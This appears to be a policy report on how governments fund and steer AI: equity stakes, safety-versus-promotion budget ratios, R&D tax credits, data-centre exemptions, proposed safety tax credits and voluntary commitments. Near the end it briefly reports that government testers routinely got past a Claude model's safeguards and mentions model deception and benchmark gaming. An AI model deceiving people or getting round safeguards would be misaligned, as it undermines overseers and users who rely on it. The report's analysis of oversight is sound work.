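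With an equity stake, the government becomes a part-owner. In August 2025 the United States agreed to take 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid out. The UK is investing in much smaller companies. It set aside up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, and the 2026–27 budget of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology includes equity investments in AI start-ups.

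Unlike a grant, an equity stake gives a government a financial interest in an AI developer's products reaching the market, and the same government may have to decide whether those products are safe enough to sell. Public ownership could also help safety, since shareholders can ask questions that regulators cannot, but a passive stake like the US government's in Intel gives little of that influence.

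### What the headline figures contain

The following measures vary in date, length and scope, so they can't be added up or ranked.

| Jurisdiction | Measure | Amount | Nature of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-defence federal AI research | About $1.7 billion a year on average | Annual public budgets |
| European Union | AI gigafactories | €30 billion | Up to €10 billion public, the rest private; no contracts awarded |
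| China | National AI investment fund, 2025 | 60 billion yuan | State-backed capital for investing in companies |
| United Kingdom | AI action plan | £2 billion | Planned public spending, including some on safety |
| United Kingdom | AI research funding | £1.6 billion over four years | Planned public spending |
| Canada | AI package in the 2024 budget | C$2.4 billion | Planned public spending, mostly on computing |
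| Japan | AI and semiconductor plan, 2024 | At least ¥10 trillion to fiscal 2030 | Grants, loans, guarantees and investment |
| South Korea | AI in the 2026 budget proposal | 10.1 trillion won | One year of proposed public spending |
| India | IndiaAI Mission, 2024 | 104 billion rupees over five years | Planned public spending |

*Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) splits the €30 billion for European AI gigafactories into about €10 billion from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) gives the same division. Of the public €10 billion, the EU has committed only €1 billion from its current budget, which member states must at least match. A further €4 billion depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028 and also needs matching. Firm public money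 is therefore about €2 billion, or one-fifteenth of the €30 billion.

No gigafactory has received any of this funding yet. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that the Commission had received no offers when it first moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December 2026. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports that it then gave bidders for one of the two lots until 30 December. The lack of offers is not strong evidence of failure, because the first extension came three weeks before the original deadline, when few consortia would have submitted a complex bid, and a Spanish group that includes Telefónica and Banco Santander is preparing one. The Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and EuroHPC expects the sites to start work within 18 months of selection.

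The EU's total budget for AI promotion is hard to find. The European Commission's *New OECD-EC Report* summarises a study that found 24 of the 27 member states had national AI strategies, but fewer than half had a dedicated budget for them. Most fund AI through general digital programmes or funds for particular sectors. The EU aims for €20 billion a year in combined public and private investment by 2030.

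Other governments also combine different kinds of funding. Japan's ¥10 trillion in funding covers chips as well as AI, and at least about ¥4 trillion of it is financial support, such as loans and investment, which the state may recover. South Korea has planned a 150 trillion won fund for several strategic industries, including AI. Half is to come from government-guaranteed bonds and half from private and other investors. China's state investment funds draw money from banks, state companies and local governments, so it is often unclear how much of a fund is central government spending.

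Announced funding totals can include old money. Canada's November 2025 budget offered C$925.6 million over five years for public AI computing, but C$800 million of that came from funds the government had already set aside, leaving C$125.6 million in new money.

The $500 billion Stargate project, announced in 2025, is a private investment plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and other partners, which President Trump presented at the White House. Liu and colleagues nevertheless list it among US government AI policies and describe American policy as involving public investment in firms like OpenAI. Without Stargate, the relevant figure is the much smaller one in the table, $1,678 million, which is Liu and colleagues' estimate of the average annual budget for US AI policies. The estimate excludes military programmes because it draws on federal records of non-defence AI research.

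The same estimates put average annual budgets at $2,640 million for China, $4,165 million for the UK and $6,000 million for Saudi Arabia. The UK figure looks far too high, probably because it includes general research programmes. Even if the £2 billion action plan and the £1.6 billion for research are entirely separate, they total £3.6 billion over four years, or about £0.9 billion a year. That is less than a third of the estimate, which covers a period when AI was a much lower priority.

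British AI spending is well documented. UKRI, the country's main public research funder, says its £1.6 billion for AI is its biggest single area of investment for 2026 to 2030, and it funds more AI work from its other budgets. The science department's accounts for 2026–27 show a £150.3 million rise in the capital budget of its digital economy unit, mainly for public computing and the Sovereign AI Unit (DSIT, 2026). A budget that Parliament has approved is a better guide to actual spending than a strategy, although departments can still move the money or leave it unspent.

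### Public money for safety

The UK has one of the largest public budgets for frontier safety, and most of it goes to the AI Security Institute, part of DSIT. DSIT (2025) allocated the institute £66 million for 2025–26 and then £60 million a year until 2029–30. Those plans were meant only to maintain current operations, and inflation would have reduced the real value of the funding. The £150.3 million increase for computing and start-ups in a single year was two and a half times the institute's £60 million annual budget.

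In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute another £120 million. Spread over three years, this would raise its annual budget from £60 million to £100 million.

The UK also runs two research programmes. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science, gave its Safeguarded AI programme a budget of £59 million to develop mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. The AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which offers grants of up to £1 million for research on making AI systems act as intended (UK AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project*). The fund holds £27 million, and its first round supported 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

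Headline totals for safety funding also include private money. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the £27 million, about a fifth, and the UK AI Security Institute lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several philanthropic funders among the other backers, so the public share is well below the total. The institute has closed applications and thinks it is unlikely to run another programme of this kind in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants.

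Other governments have set aside smaller sums for AI safety. The US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the safety institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology in fiscal 2024. Canada's 2024 budget gave C$50 million to a new AI safety institute. When India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, it allocated 204.6 million rupees to the part called "Safe and Trusted AI".

These figures allow a rough ratio for three countries. In each case the safety money is subtracted from the total before the division.

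| Package | Safety | Promotion | Safety to promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK action plan | £240m | £2,000m − £240m = £1,760m | 1 to 7 |
| UK action plan and UKRI's AI funding | £240m | £1,760m + £1,600m = £3,360m | 1 to 14 |
| The same, with the October 2026 package | £240m + £120m = £360m | £3,360m + £206m = £3,566m | 1 to 10 |
| Canada, 2024 budget | C$50m | C$2,400m − C$50m = C$2,350m | 1 to 47 |
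| India, IndiaAI Mission | ₹0.2bn | ₹103.7bn − ₹0.2bn = ₹103.5bn | 1 to 506 |

The UK figure is a range because UKRI delivers some programmes on DSIT's behalf, and part of its £1.6 billion may be the same money as the action plan's £2 billion. If all £1.6 billion were, the second row would be the same as the first.

The £206 million in the third row is the part of the October package that does not go to security. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) added up the items in the package and found a total of £621 million, with £415 million going to security. The Treasury's own figures add up to the same £415 million: £165 million for biosecurity, £120 million for the AI Security Institute, £70 million for finding software vulnerabilities and £60 million for cyber defence. Only the institute's share clearly counts as safety spending, because its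 purpose is to reduce harm from AI systems. Much of the rest uses AI to defend against germs and hackers, whether or not the attackers use AI. Counting all £415 million as safety would give £655 million against £3,566 million, or about 1 to 5.

General research grants also fund some safety work without labelling it as such. UKRI's strategy lists explainable AI and systems that keep a human in the loop among its priorities, and both could reasonably count as safety research. If a tenth of UKRI's £1.6 billion went to such work, safety funding would rise by £160 million to £520 million, promotion funding would fall to £3,406 million, and the ratio of safety to promotion would be about 1 to 7. Adding Safeguarded AI would raise safety's share slightly more.

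The Canadian and Indian ratios have the same weakness and are older. Each also covers only a single budget package, which may include a safety institute as one small item but miss related university work funded by ordinary research grants. In India, even if safety spending were undercounted a hundredfold, promotion spending would still be about five times as large. No plausible correction would make safety and promotion spending equal in any of these countries.

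Governments that spend on AI spend mostly on promoting it, so the figures support the part of the common claim that concerns money. The gap in spending does not mean that safety is underfunded by the same factor, because testing a model costs much less than building the data centre that trains it, and a regulator can impose an expensive duty on companies at almost no cost to the government.

### How far public money can sway the companies

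Public budgets are small next to those of the biggest companies. Fortune, in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), put planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. The total is about $740 billion. Not all of it is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses, but data centres account for most of the recent growth.

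At that rate, the four companies spend as much in about six days as the entire public contribution to the EU gigafactories, which is supposed to last for years. They spend the equivalent of the AI Security Institute's original annual budget of £60 million in about an hour. A grant of the usual size will not persuade a company like that to change how it develops its models.

Governments have more leverage over smaller recipients. A university group cannot train a large model without somebody else's chips, and a start-up may depend on a single public investor. The European Commission estimates that each gigafactory would need at least €4–5 billion, and a consortium that relies on public orders for a third of its computing costs has good reason to accept the buyer's terms. This leverage depends on the public share of a particular project, which can be large even when the public share of the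 whole industry is tiny.

Even a big company can need government money enough to accept the government as a shareholder. Intel did so to get $8.9 billion when it was losing money and building expensive factories. Nvidia or Microsoft would have had far less reason to agree.

Funding can also give AI developers influence over governments. The UK's new AI biosecurity laboratory will receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, twice the £100 million the government is contributing. The credits are prepaid access to the companies' models, so they probably cost the companies less than their face value. Even so, a government that relies on developers for a large share of a laboratory's resources will find it harder to be strict with them.

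### Whether promotion money works

DSIT estimates that each pound of public research spending attracts about £2 of private research spending and produces £8 of net benefits in the long run. The EU hopes the gigafactories will attract private money at the same two-to-one ratio. The British estimate is a poor guide to what an extra pound for AI would do, because it is an average across all of science and comes from the department that distributes the money.

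Studies of individual programmes can be more convincing. The economist Sabrina Howell compared American energy start-ups that ranked just above the cut-off for a government research grant with others just below it. The two groups were otherwise similar, so the grant probably caused the difference in their later success. An early-stage award roughly doubled a firm's chance of getting venture capital. Larger second-stage grants did much less, which suggests that the timing of public money matters more than the amount.

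For AI, the broadest evidence is Liu and colleagues' study of 42 countries. They identified about 1.57 million AI patent filings from 2006 to 2019 by training a classifier on American patents that the US patent office had labelled. They linked the filings to inventors and took their list of policies from the OECD's database. To remove general innovation schemes, they ran each policy description through ChatGPT-4o ten times and kept only the policies it classified as both national and about AI at least seven times.

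The analysis compares inventors before and after their country's first national AI policy, using inventors in countries that had not yet adopted one, or never did, as the control group. In simplified notation, the model is

Yᵢₜ = β × Policyᵢₜ + φᵢ + λₜ + εᵢₜ,

where Yᵢₜ is the output of inventor i in year t, and Policy switches from 0 to 1 when the inventor's country adopts its first policy. The term φᵢ absorbs everything fixed about the inventor, such as talent, λₜ absorbs whatever happened to all inventors that year, and εᵢₜ is the unexplained remainder. The full version builds a separate comparison for each group of adopting countries, so that early adopters never serve as controls for late ones. For counts, a coefficient β translates into a percentage change of e^β − 1.

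After a policy began, inventors filed about 9% fewer AI patents than expected from the control group (β = −0.095). Their output weighted by later citations was 37.5% lower (β = −0.471), and average citations per patent were 30% lower. These declines are relative, as productivity rose in both groups but more slowly in the countries with policies.

Liu and colleagues argue that the policies worked as intended, by pushing scientists towards riskier projects. They call a patent novel if no other patent filed in the same year closely resembles its text. After a policy, the share of novel patents rose by 2.8 percentage points, an increase of about 11%, and their number rose by 3.4%. Novel patents were about 30% more likely than other patents to receive no citations, but also 12% more likely to be among the most-cited tenth. Countries where the novel share rose most also tended to have the largest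 declines in total patents (correlation −0.41).

If that is right, the losses should be temporary. Output did begin to recover about three years after a policy started. By the eighth year, the number of breakthrough patents (the top 1% by citations) was significantly above the level predicted from the control group, though the total number of patents was still below it. But the data end in 2019, so only countries that adopted a policy by 2011 can have eighth-year data. The United States is one of those few, since its first policy in the dataset is the National Robotics Initiative of 2011. The late recovery may therefore reflect conditions in America in the 2010s more than the effects of AI policy in general.

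The decline itself is better supported. It held when the researchers left out the United States, China or both, which matters because China's patent boom could have distorted the comparison. Patents outside AI did not fall significantly. When the researchers assigned policy dates to countries at random, only about 3% of the simulations produced a comparable decline.

Other explanations are possible. Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, in *Innovation Policy and Inventors' Productivity*, an earlier version of the paper, put more weight on the difficulty of choosing projects. Governments did tend to fund novel work by prominent inventors, but they often missed the projects that later had the highest impact. The newer version presents the same decline mainly as a result of exploration. Both could be true, and the patent data cannot easily distinguish a bold project that failed from a bad one that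 an official should have rejected. Some European countries had fewer patents and less novelty, which exploration does not explain. Liu and colleagues suspect that regulation and guidance reduced inventors' flexibility there, but they do not test this directly.

Companies may also have moved from patents to trade secrets as AI became more valuable. The researchers looked for this shift in military AI patents and found no significant change. That is a reasonable check on government secrecy, but it is weak evidence about whether commercial laboratories keep training methods secret.

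The study also treats a country's first policy as a single event, whether it was a research grant programme, a computing centre or a strategy document. A further test using budget size gave similar results, but the design does not isolate the effect of any one tool. The number of policies is also uncertain. The study gives 120 in one passage and 188 in another, and the second figure appears to be left over from the earlier version.

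Above all, the data end before generative AI and the gigafactories, and before governments began buying shares in chipmakers. They cover a period when most promotion money went to researchers. Today's largest sums are meant for data centres and companies. Patents are a poor measure of success there, and the public money may mainly change who owns the chips and which country they are in.

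## Tax relief

A $10 million tax break for a company leaves the government $10 million worse off, just as a grant of that size would. Unlike with a grant, officials don't choose the project, and legislators usually don't vote on the money each year. The U.S. Treasury's *Tax Expenditures Fiscal Year 2027* calls such losses "tax expenditures" and treats them as possible alternatives to spending or regulation. The three kinds that matter most for AI are research tax credits, immediate deduction of research and equipment costs, and sales-tax exemptions for data centres.

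### The American research credit

A deduction lowers a company's taxable profit, while a credit lowers its tax bill. At the US corporate rate of 21%, a $1 deduction saves 21 cents and a $1 credit saves $1.

The United States has had a research credit since 1981. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) describes the two main versions, of which the simpler is

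credit = 14% × (this year's qualifying spending − half the average of the previous three years).

Qualifying spending includes researchers' wages, supplies and part of the cost of contract research. Buying equipment generally does not count, but the statute covers payments for the use of computers in research, which matters to AI firms that rent chips.

A firm that has averaged $100 million a year in research spending now spends $120 million. Its credit is 14% of the amount above half its average, which is 14% of $70 million, or $9.8 million before other adjustments. Spending a further $10 million raises the credit by $1.4 million, whether the money pays for research on making models safer or on making them more capable.

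The real gain is smaller, because this year's spending raises the amount that the firm must subtract in later years. The extra $10 million adds $3.33 million to the three-year average, half of which the firm subtracts, so the subtraction grows by $1.67 million. This reduces the firm's credit by about $233,000 in each of the next three years, or $0.7 million in total. Because these losses come later, they are worth slightly less in today's money, and the Congressional Research Service estimates the effective rate at about 8%. The firm must also subtract the credit from its research deduction. A firm that makes a loss may have no tax to offset, although it can carry the credit forward for up to 20 years, and small start-ups can use some of it against payroll tax.

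Existing relief subsidises safety research that qualifies, but does not favour it over other research. In practice it may slightly disadvantage safety work, because the statute excludes routine quality-control testing and social science research. A standard pre-release check or a study of how people misuse chatbots may therefore get no relief.

A tax credit that treats capability and safety research equally also has unequal results when a laboratory spends more on one than the other. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel say in *Racing to Safety* that AI laboratories invest tens to hundreds of times more in capability than in safety. If a laboratory spends $50 on capability for every $1 on safety, a credit that raises both by 10% adds $5 of capability research and 10 cents of safety research.

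The usual argument for the credit, as for grants, is that a firm captures only part of the value of its research. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the social return on research is two to four times the private return. It notes that rivals racing to be first may together spend too much, but it reads the evidence as showing that the benefits outweigh this on average across the economy. That average is weak evidence about a race to build frontier models, where the spillovers may include accidents.

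### Immediate deductions and what they cost

Companies ordinarily deduct the cost of a long-lived asset over several years. The American tax law of July 2025 lets firms deduct the cost of domestic research and most equipment immediately (Cilluffo, Buffie and Driessen, 2025). They must still spread foreign research costs over 15 years.

The benefit of deducting the full cost at once is mostly that the company saves tax sooner. A profitable company that buys $100 million of AI servers saves $21 million in tax this year, instead of, say, $4.2 million a year for five years. The total is the same, but at a discount rate of 7% the five instalments are worth $18.4 million today, so deducting at once is worth about $2.6 million more.

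| US measure | Period | Revenue cost |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate deduction of equipment, 2025 law | 2025–34 | $362.7 billion |
| Immediate deduction of domestic research, 2025 law | 2025–34 | $141.5 billion |
| Faster write-off of factory buildings, 2025 law | 2025–34 | $141.4 billion |
| Larger credit for chip factories, 2025 law | 2025–34 | $14.9 billion |
| Corporate research credit and research deductions | 2025 only | $74 billion |
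| Texas sales-tax exemption for data centres | Each year | Over $1 billion |

The first four figures are the cost of the changes in the law according to the Joint Committee on Taxation (2025), Congress's tax estimators. The $74 billion figure comes from the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, a fiscal think tank, and overlaps with the second row. The research deduction costs far more in the early years, falling from $53.8 billion in 2025 to $2.4 billion in 2034, because a firm that deducts early has less to deduct later. In a letter about one part of the change, catch-up deductions for earlier research, the Joint Committee on Taxation found no overall effect on revenue across the ten years.

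All the federal figures cover the whole economy, including drug trials and farm machinery, and nobody publishes AI's share. An AI share of only 2.3% of the $74 billion would match the roughly $1.7 billion a year that the federal government spends on non-defence AI research.

OpenAI asked the Trump administration to extend the tax credit for chip factories to AI servers, data centres and power equipment, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI asks U.S. to expand CHIPS Act tax credit*.

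### State exemptions for data centres

Most American states charge sales tax on equipment, but around 38 to 40 of them exempt data centres, according to *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks* (Robinson, 2026). Unlike a faster deduction, the exemption saves tax permanently. In a state with a 6% tax, it is worth $60 million on $1 billion of servers, and the operator may get it again when it replaces them.

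The cost of data centre tax exemptions has grown quickly. Cobler and Mahajan (2026, *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*) expect the Texas programme to become the most expensive of its kind in the country. Several states are now repealing or narrowing their exemptions, which could raise the cost of new projects by 7% or more (Collins, 2026, *Torrent of states repeal data center tax exemptions*). North Carolina's budget deal of July 2026 trimmed the breaks, although the governor wanted to end them all (Skibell, 2026, *North Carolina budget deal would trim but not eliminate data center tax breaks*). Virginia approved the first statewide tax on data centres' electricity use but kept its exemption (Taylor, 2026, *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive*).

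Washington State has ended its tax exemption for replacement servers, a change the governor's office expects to raise $60 million a year. Governor Bob Ferguson now wants to end its last exemption, for new data centres, and to make operators publish their water and energy use, but the legislature has yet to approve this. Public anger about electricity bills, water and lost revenue is behind these changes, and concern about the safety of the AI models themselves has played almost no part.

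### Britain and China

Since April 2024, Britain has given most companies a taxable credit worth 20% of qualifying research costs. A company that spends an extra £10 million on qualifying research keeps £1.5 million of credit after corporation tax at 25%. Cloud computing and data licences count as qualifying costs, which helps AI firms. Britain also lets companies deduct the cost of most new equipment immediately.

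China uses a deduction instead of a credit. Firms in most industries can deduct 200% of their research costs, a rule the government made permanent in 2023. If a firm spends an extra 10 million yuan on research, the additional 100% deduction saves it 2.5 million yuan at the standard 25% tax rate, or 1.5 million at the 15% rate for approved high-technology firms.

Both are more generous at the margin than the American credit, which has an effective rate of about 8%, and neither pays a higher rate for safety research than for other research.

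### A higher credit for safety research

No tax measure aimed specifically at AI safety appears to be in force anywhere. Two web searches and one preprint archive search for safety tax credits and taxes on AI risk found only proposals. The searches did not cover databases of statutes or bills, so a minor provision could exist.

The most developed American proposal is *AI Security Tax Incentive* (2025), in which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation calls for a 25% tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings and maintain a public policy for handling dangerous capabilities. The credit would expire after ten years. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported that the group was campaigning to include the credit in that year's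 budget bill, but Congress passed the bill without it.

If the firm in the earlier example could claim both credits, a further $10 million of safety research would earn it $2.5 million from this credit and $1.4 million from the existing one. The same amount of capability research would earn only the $1.4 million.

That assumes a true tax credit. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel gives the group's own example of a company with $1 billion of income and $40 million of qualifying research, but describes the resulting $10 million as income exempt from tax. At a 21% rate, exempting $10 million saves the company only $2.1 million, about 5% of what it spent on the research. The proposal needs to specify whether it offers a credit or an exemption.

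The spending condition is also awkward. A firm that spends $40 million qualifies if it spent $39 million the year before, but gets nothing if it spent $41 million. A laboratory that built a large safety team early and kept it steady would lose out to one that started late, and a firm could cut spending one year to qualify the next. Paying only for the increase would remove the all-or-nothing cutoff, but the Congressional Research Service says that the ordinary credit's attempt to reward only additional research has not worked.

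The argument for a tax credit for AI safety is that it would influence how companies spend additional money. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) compares it with the US tax credit for orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases. Drug companies already had money, and the credit changed which diseases they worked on. AI companies also choose how to divide their resources. OpenAI promised its long-term safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured and, according to Arbel, gave it 1% to 2%. A credit might help a research director win more resources for safety.

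Economic theory gives some support for tax credits for AI safety spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. The businesses tend to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because they lose customers if their products are unsafe. The supplier may invest too little, because its fees capture only part of what its safety work is worth to the businesses. A credit would therefore do the most good if it went to model developers. The paper covers everyday errors such as toxic output or bad advice, but not catastrophic risks.

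The main objection is relabelling. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, and a company could book much of that work as safety. Arbel replies that firms have little reason to divert modest safety subsidies into capability research, on which they already spend heavily. But without diverting any subsidy, a firm could claim the higher rate on work it would have done anyway, and with 25% of the cost at stake, the paperwork would be well worth doing.

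The orphan-drug comparison is weakest here because a regulator can count how many people have a disease but has no similar measure of whether a project is about safety. The eight research areas in the American proposal include "human-AI collaboration", which could cover much ordinary product design. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a theoretical paper on dividing computing power between safety and capability, finds that a fixed rule loses little when safety work does not also advance capability. When it does, the loss changes, so even an honest claim may be hard to value.

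An online forum post, *Tax incentives for AI safety*, suggests a narrower form of relief, an extra 50% deduction for safety researchers' pay. At a 21% tax rate, the extra deduction saves a company 10.5 cents per dollar of salary. Tax authorities can check payroll more easily than research, but companies could easily change job titles to qualify.

Arbel also proposes a credit for customers who buy certified AI services, modelled on tax breaks for efficient appliances. It could reach foreign developers that want American customers. An appliance's efficiency can be measured with a meter, but Arbel's certificate would have to cover resistance to deception by the model itself, for which no reliable test exists. The credit would also subsidise AI use, so classified by aim, it would count as both safety and promotion.

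### Taxes on risky development

The textbook way to discourage a harmful activity is to tax it at the cost it imposes on others. For a catastrophic risk, that cost is the added probability of disaster multiplied by the damage. For a disaster that would cause $10 trillion in damage, the right tax on training a new model is $10 million if training adds a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and $1 billion if it adds a one-in-ten-thousand chance. Nobody can currently say which probability is closer to the true one.

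Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, who favour carefully targeted AI taxes, accept that such risks are speculative and hard to measure. They consider several substitutes, each with a flaw:

- A windfall tax on unusually high profits would reach the largest developers, but it would charge a careful company as much as a reckless one.
- A threshold based on training compute or model size would be closer to the risk, but firms could restructure to stay just below it.
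- Lower tax for models that do well on safety benchmarks would reward the right thing in principle, but firms might learn to pass the test without reducing the danger.

*Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy* discusses an early proposal by Brian Slesinsky for a small tax on each request that software sends to a language model. The tax was meant to discourage people from leaving models running in unsupervised loops. AI agents now routinely run that way, so the tax would fall on a huge amount of ordinary work. It would also not apply to training new models.

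A tax on computing power would cover AI training, but its effect on safety is uncertain even in theory. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who split their spending between safety and performance. When the developers are evenly matched, more expensive computing improves safety only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. Data-centre tax exemptions make computing cheaper, so the same reasoning applies to them in reverse.

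Any of these taxes might drive training abroad, and a company might treat paying the tax as permission to carry on. Faivre and Cen stress the second risk for irreversible harms, where compensation afterwards is of little use.

Raising money for oversight is a much easier aim, because the tax rate does not have to match the risk. The US Congress provided up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's model-testing body at NIST. NIST requested $73 million for all its AI work in fiscal 2027. A levy of 0.01% on the roughly $740 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026 would raise about $74 million, if all of it were taxable in the United States. Tobacco companies already pay fees towards their own regulation. IPS Journal's *Why we should tax AI* suggests reserving AI tax revenue for purposes such as safety research.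 The law would need to earmark the money, or governments could spend it on anything.

The Senate can pass tax bills with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, but it needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster on most other bills. The AI taxes that American senators have proposed so far are mainly meant to share wealth, support workers and pay for energy. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, for example, would take shares in large AI companies for a public fund.

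### Why safety conditions fit tax relief badly

Tax relief goes to any company that meets the legal definition, whereas a funder can refuse or negotiate a grant. The company claims the relief on its own tax return, usually after the work is done. The tax office may audit the claim later, but it doesn't choose between applicants.

Tax relief for AI safety needs a definition that an accountant can check. An accountant can verify wages, invoices and the date a server went into use, but not whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Narotzki, a tax scholar reviewing an earlier draft of Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's work, points out that tax authorities may lack the expertise to judge claims about AI. American tax returns are also confidential, so outside researchers could not see which projects a company had claimed as safety work.

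Another problem is that a model's dangers may appear years after the company has claimed its credit. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers, but the government would first have to prove that a developer was unsafe, which is the same technical question and harder to settle in law. The threat would also do little to deter a developer that makes losses and has used little relief.

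Tax relief would work better with simple conditions that a tax office can check, such as whether a company has published a safety policy or holds a certificate from a body that tests models. With a certificate, the testers do the difficult work of assessing the models, and the tax system only delivers the reward. A government with competent testers could also require the same certificate for a grant or contract, where officials can ask questions before they pay.

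Data-centre exemptions allow more conditions, because a state can require an operator to report its water and electricity use and check the figures against the utility's records. But the company that claims the exemption may be a landlord that does not control which models its tenants train there.

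## Guidance, standards and voluntary commitments

A tax office can check whether an AI developer holds a safety certificate, but another body has to decide what the certificate requires. Most work on such requirements has produced non-binding instruments: principles, risk frameworks, technical standards, company pledges and testing agreements.

Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant of Arizona State University collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI from 2001 to 2019 and described them in Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*. About 90% date from 2017 to 2019. The public sector created 36%, and alliances of governments, companies and non-profits created another 21%. Only about 30% publicly mention any means of enforcement or implementation, such as a committee or a set of indicators. The most common themes were education and lost jobs, transparency, and ethics, so the survey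 mostly shows how soft law worked before governments applied it to frontier safety.

In the United States, the Obama and Trump administrations both turned to guidance and workshops before binding rules, according to *U.S. Artificial Intelligence Governance in the Obama-Trump Years* by Thierer, a researcher at the free-market Mercatus Center. Barack Obama wanted "a relatively light touch" at first, with heavy investment in research. Thierer traces this approach to 1997, when the Clinton administration urged governments to let online business regulate itself where possible.

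### Who writes them and what a company does

| Instrument | Who writes it | What a company does | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, such as the OECD's of 2019 | Governments together | Interprets them for its own work | Nothing |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | A US agency, after public comment | Assesses its risks and sets its own targets | Nothing |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Experts from national standards bodies | Sets up a management system and hires an auditor | It gets no certificate, or loses the one it has |
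| Seoul commitments | The British and South Korean governments, with the companies | Publishes a safety framework and follows it | Public criticism |
| Testing agreement | A safety institute and a developer | Gives testers access to its models | The institute loses access |

A company that uses the NIST framework lists the ways its system could cause harm, chooses how to measure them, ranks the risks and decides what to do about each. It can then compare its current practice with the practice it wants and work on the difference. But the company decides how much risk is acceptable, and NIST doesn't inspect or certify anyone, so a reckless company could follow every step and still release a dangerous product.

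ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers the policies, responsibilities and records through which an organisation manages AI. An accredited outside auditor reads the documents, checks whether staff follow them and issues a certificate, normally valid for three years with a smaller audit each year. The auditor examines how the company makes decisions but does not test whether its model would help someone build a weapon.

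According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, 16 companies, including American, Chinese and Emirati firms, pledged at the May 2024 summit not to develop or deploy a model or system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. Each company also agreed to publish a framework defining the risks it would consider intolerable, so, as with the NIST framework, the company itself decides how much risk is acceptable.

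Testing agreements give a government body access to a model, often before its public release. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* dates the first American agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to August 2024. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's model-testing body, has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that testers can see what the model could do for someone who bypassed them. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some testing can take place in classified facilities.

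The test results inform the government and may persuade the developer to fix something, but they do not give the government the power to block a release. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published a joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in which testers routinely got past the model's built-in safeguards. Anthropic had already released the model, and neither institute could withdraw it.

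An executive order of June 2026 asked American developers to give early access to their models voluntarily. Companies still did not have to share information about their latest models, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Secrecy makes sense for the details of a bioweapons test, but it is harder to defend for the whole framework, because outsiders cannot judge whether companies are keeping to terms they have not seen.

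### Whether companies keep their promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of compliance. It covers eight promises that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities and labelling AI-generated content. The researchers split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledge's own wording, and gave a company a point only where they found enough evidence in what it had published by the end of 2024.

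The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies scored worst on their promise to secure model weights, the files that contain what a model has learned. They averaged 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

These scores probably understate compliance because they treat a lack of public information as failure. Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it. Apple had signed five months before the cut-off, and some signatories mostly don't develop large models. The scores could also overstate the pledges' effect, because companies earned points for things they would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the scheme, which made nobody responsible for checking compliance.

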